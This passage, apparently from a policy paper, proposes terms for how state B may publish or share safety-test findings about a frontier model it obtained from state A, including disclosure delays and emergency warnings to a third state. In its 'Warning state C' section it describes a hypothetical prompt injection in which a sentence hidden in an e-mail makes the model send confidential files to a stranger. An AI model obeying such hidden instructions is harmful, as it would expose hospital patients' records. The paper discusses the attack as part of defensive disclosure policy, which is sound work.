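A test report contains none of A's weights, and the definition of derived models proposed earlier leaves ordinary outputs outside A's control. But an extraction rule as broad as ORCON's could easily cover the report's findings, so the agreement should explicitly exempt them.

A would have some good reasons to object to immediate publication. Reports might be wrong, include the exact request that defeats the model's safeguards, or reveal to a hostile state which software the model can attack. A would also have worse reasons, because publication could embarrass its government and drive customers away from the company that made the model.

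A sensible compromise would give A 30 days to correct mistakes and to ask B to remove details that would help an attacker. A could delay publication for up to 90 days while the company repaired a serious flaw, but could not veto the conclusion. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, usually gives companies the same 90 days. Some faults in a model take longer to repair, because the model may need further training and every holder must then replace its copy. B could then report the fault on time but keep the method of exploiting it secret, much as an intelligence service issues a tearline.

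B's testers may still soften their conclusions if they need A's goodwill to get the next model. AISI published its findings on the OpenAI models even though it relies on voluntary access, so this pressure does not always work. A fixed right to test each version that B receives would reduce the pressure further.

The threat to stop sharing is also less convincing with AI models than it was in the intelligence cases, because A gains a lot when B's testers find a fault that A's own testers missed, but little when B's parliament reads one of A's intelligence reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

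### Warning state C

Suppose B's testers find that a sentence hidden in an ordinary e-mail can make A's model send confidential files to a stranger. State C uses the same model in its hospitals. B wants to warn C, but A has not replied to B's message.

In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about the risks and abilities of frontier models, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The announcement does not mention asking the developer or its government first. If Britain obtained a model from the United States under a strict third-party rule, British testers might need American permission before telling their Canadian colleagues about a fault in it.

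A should normally send the warning, because it knows who has the model and B may not know that C has it. B would report a dangerous fault to A within 24 hours, and A would then have 72 hours to warn every other holder. If A did nothing, or if people were in immediate danger, B could warn C directly. B's warning would include only what C needed to protect itself, such as an instruction to disconnect the model from e-mail until further notice.

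American intelligence practice has precedents for this. The emergency procedure for ORCON material lets an agency share first and report to the originator afterwards when lives are at risk. A 2015 directive generally requires American agencies that learn of a threat to kill or seriously injure someone to warn the intended victim, although they can withhold a warning that would endanger their sources. In March 2024 the United States warned even Russia of a planned attack on large gatherings, about two weeks before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

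A warning carries much less risk than an emergency transfer of the weights, which the consent procedure rules out. A mistaken warning from B would leave C's hospitals without a tool for a few days, while B's silence about a real problem could let a criminal obtain the medical records of C's patients.
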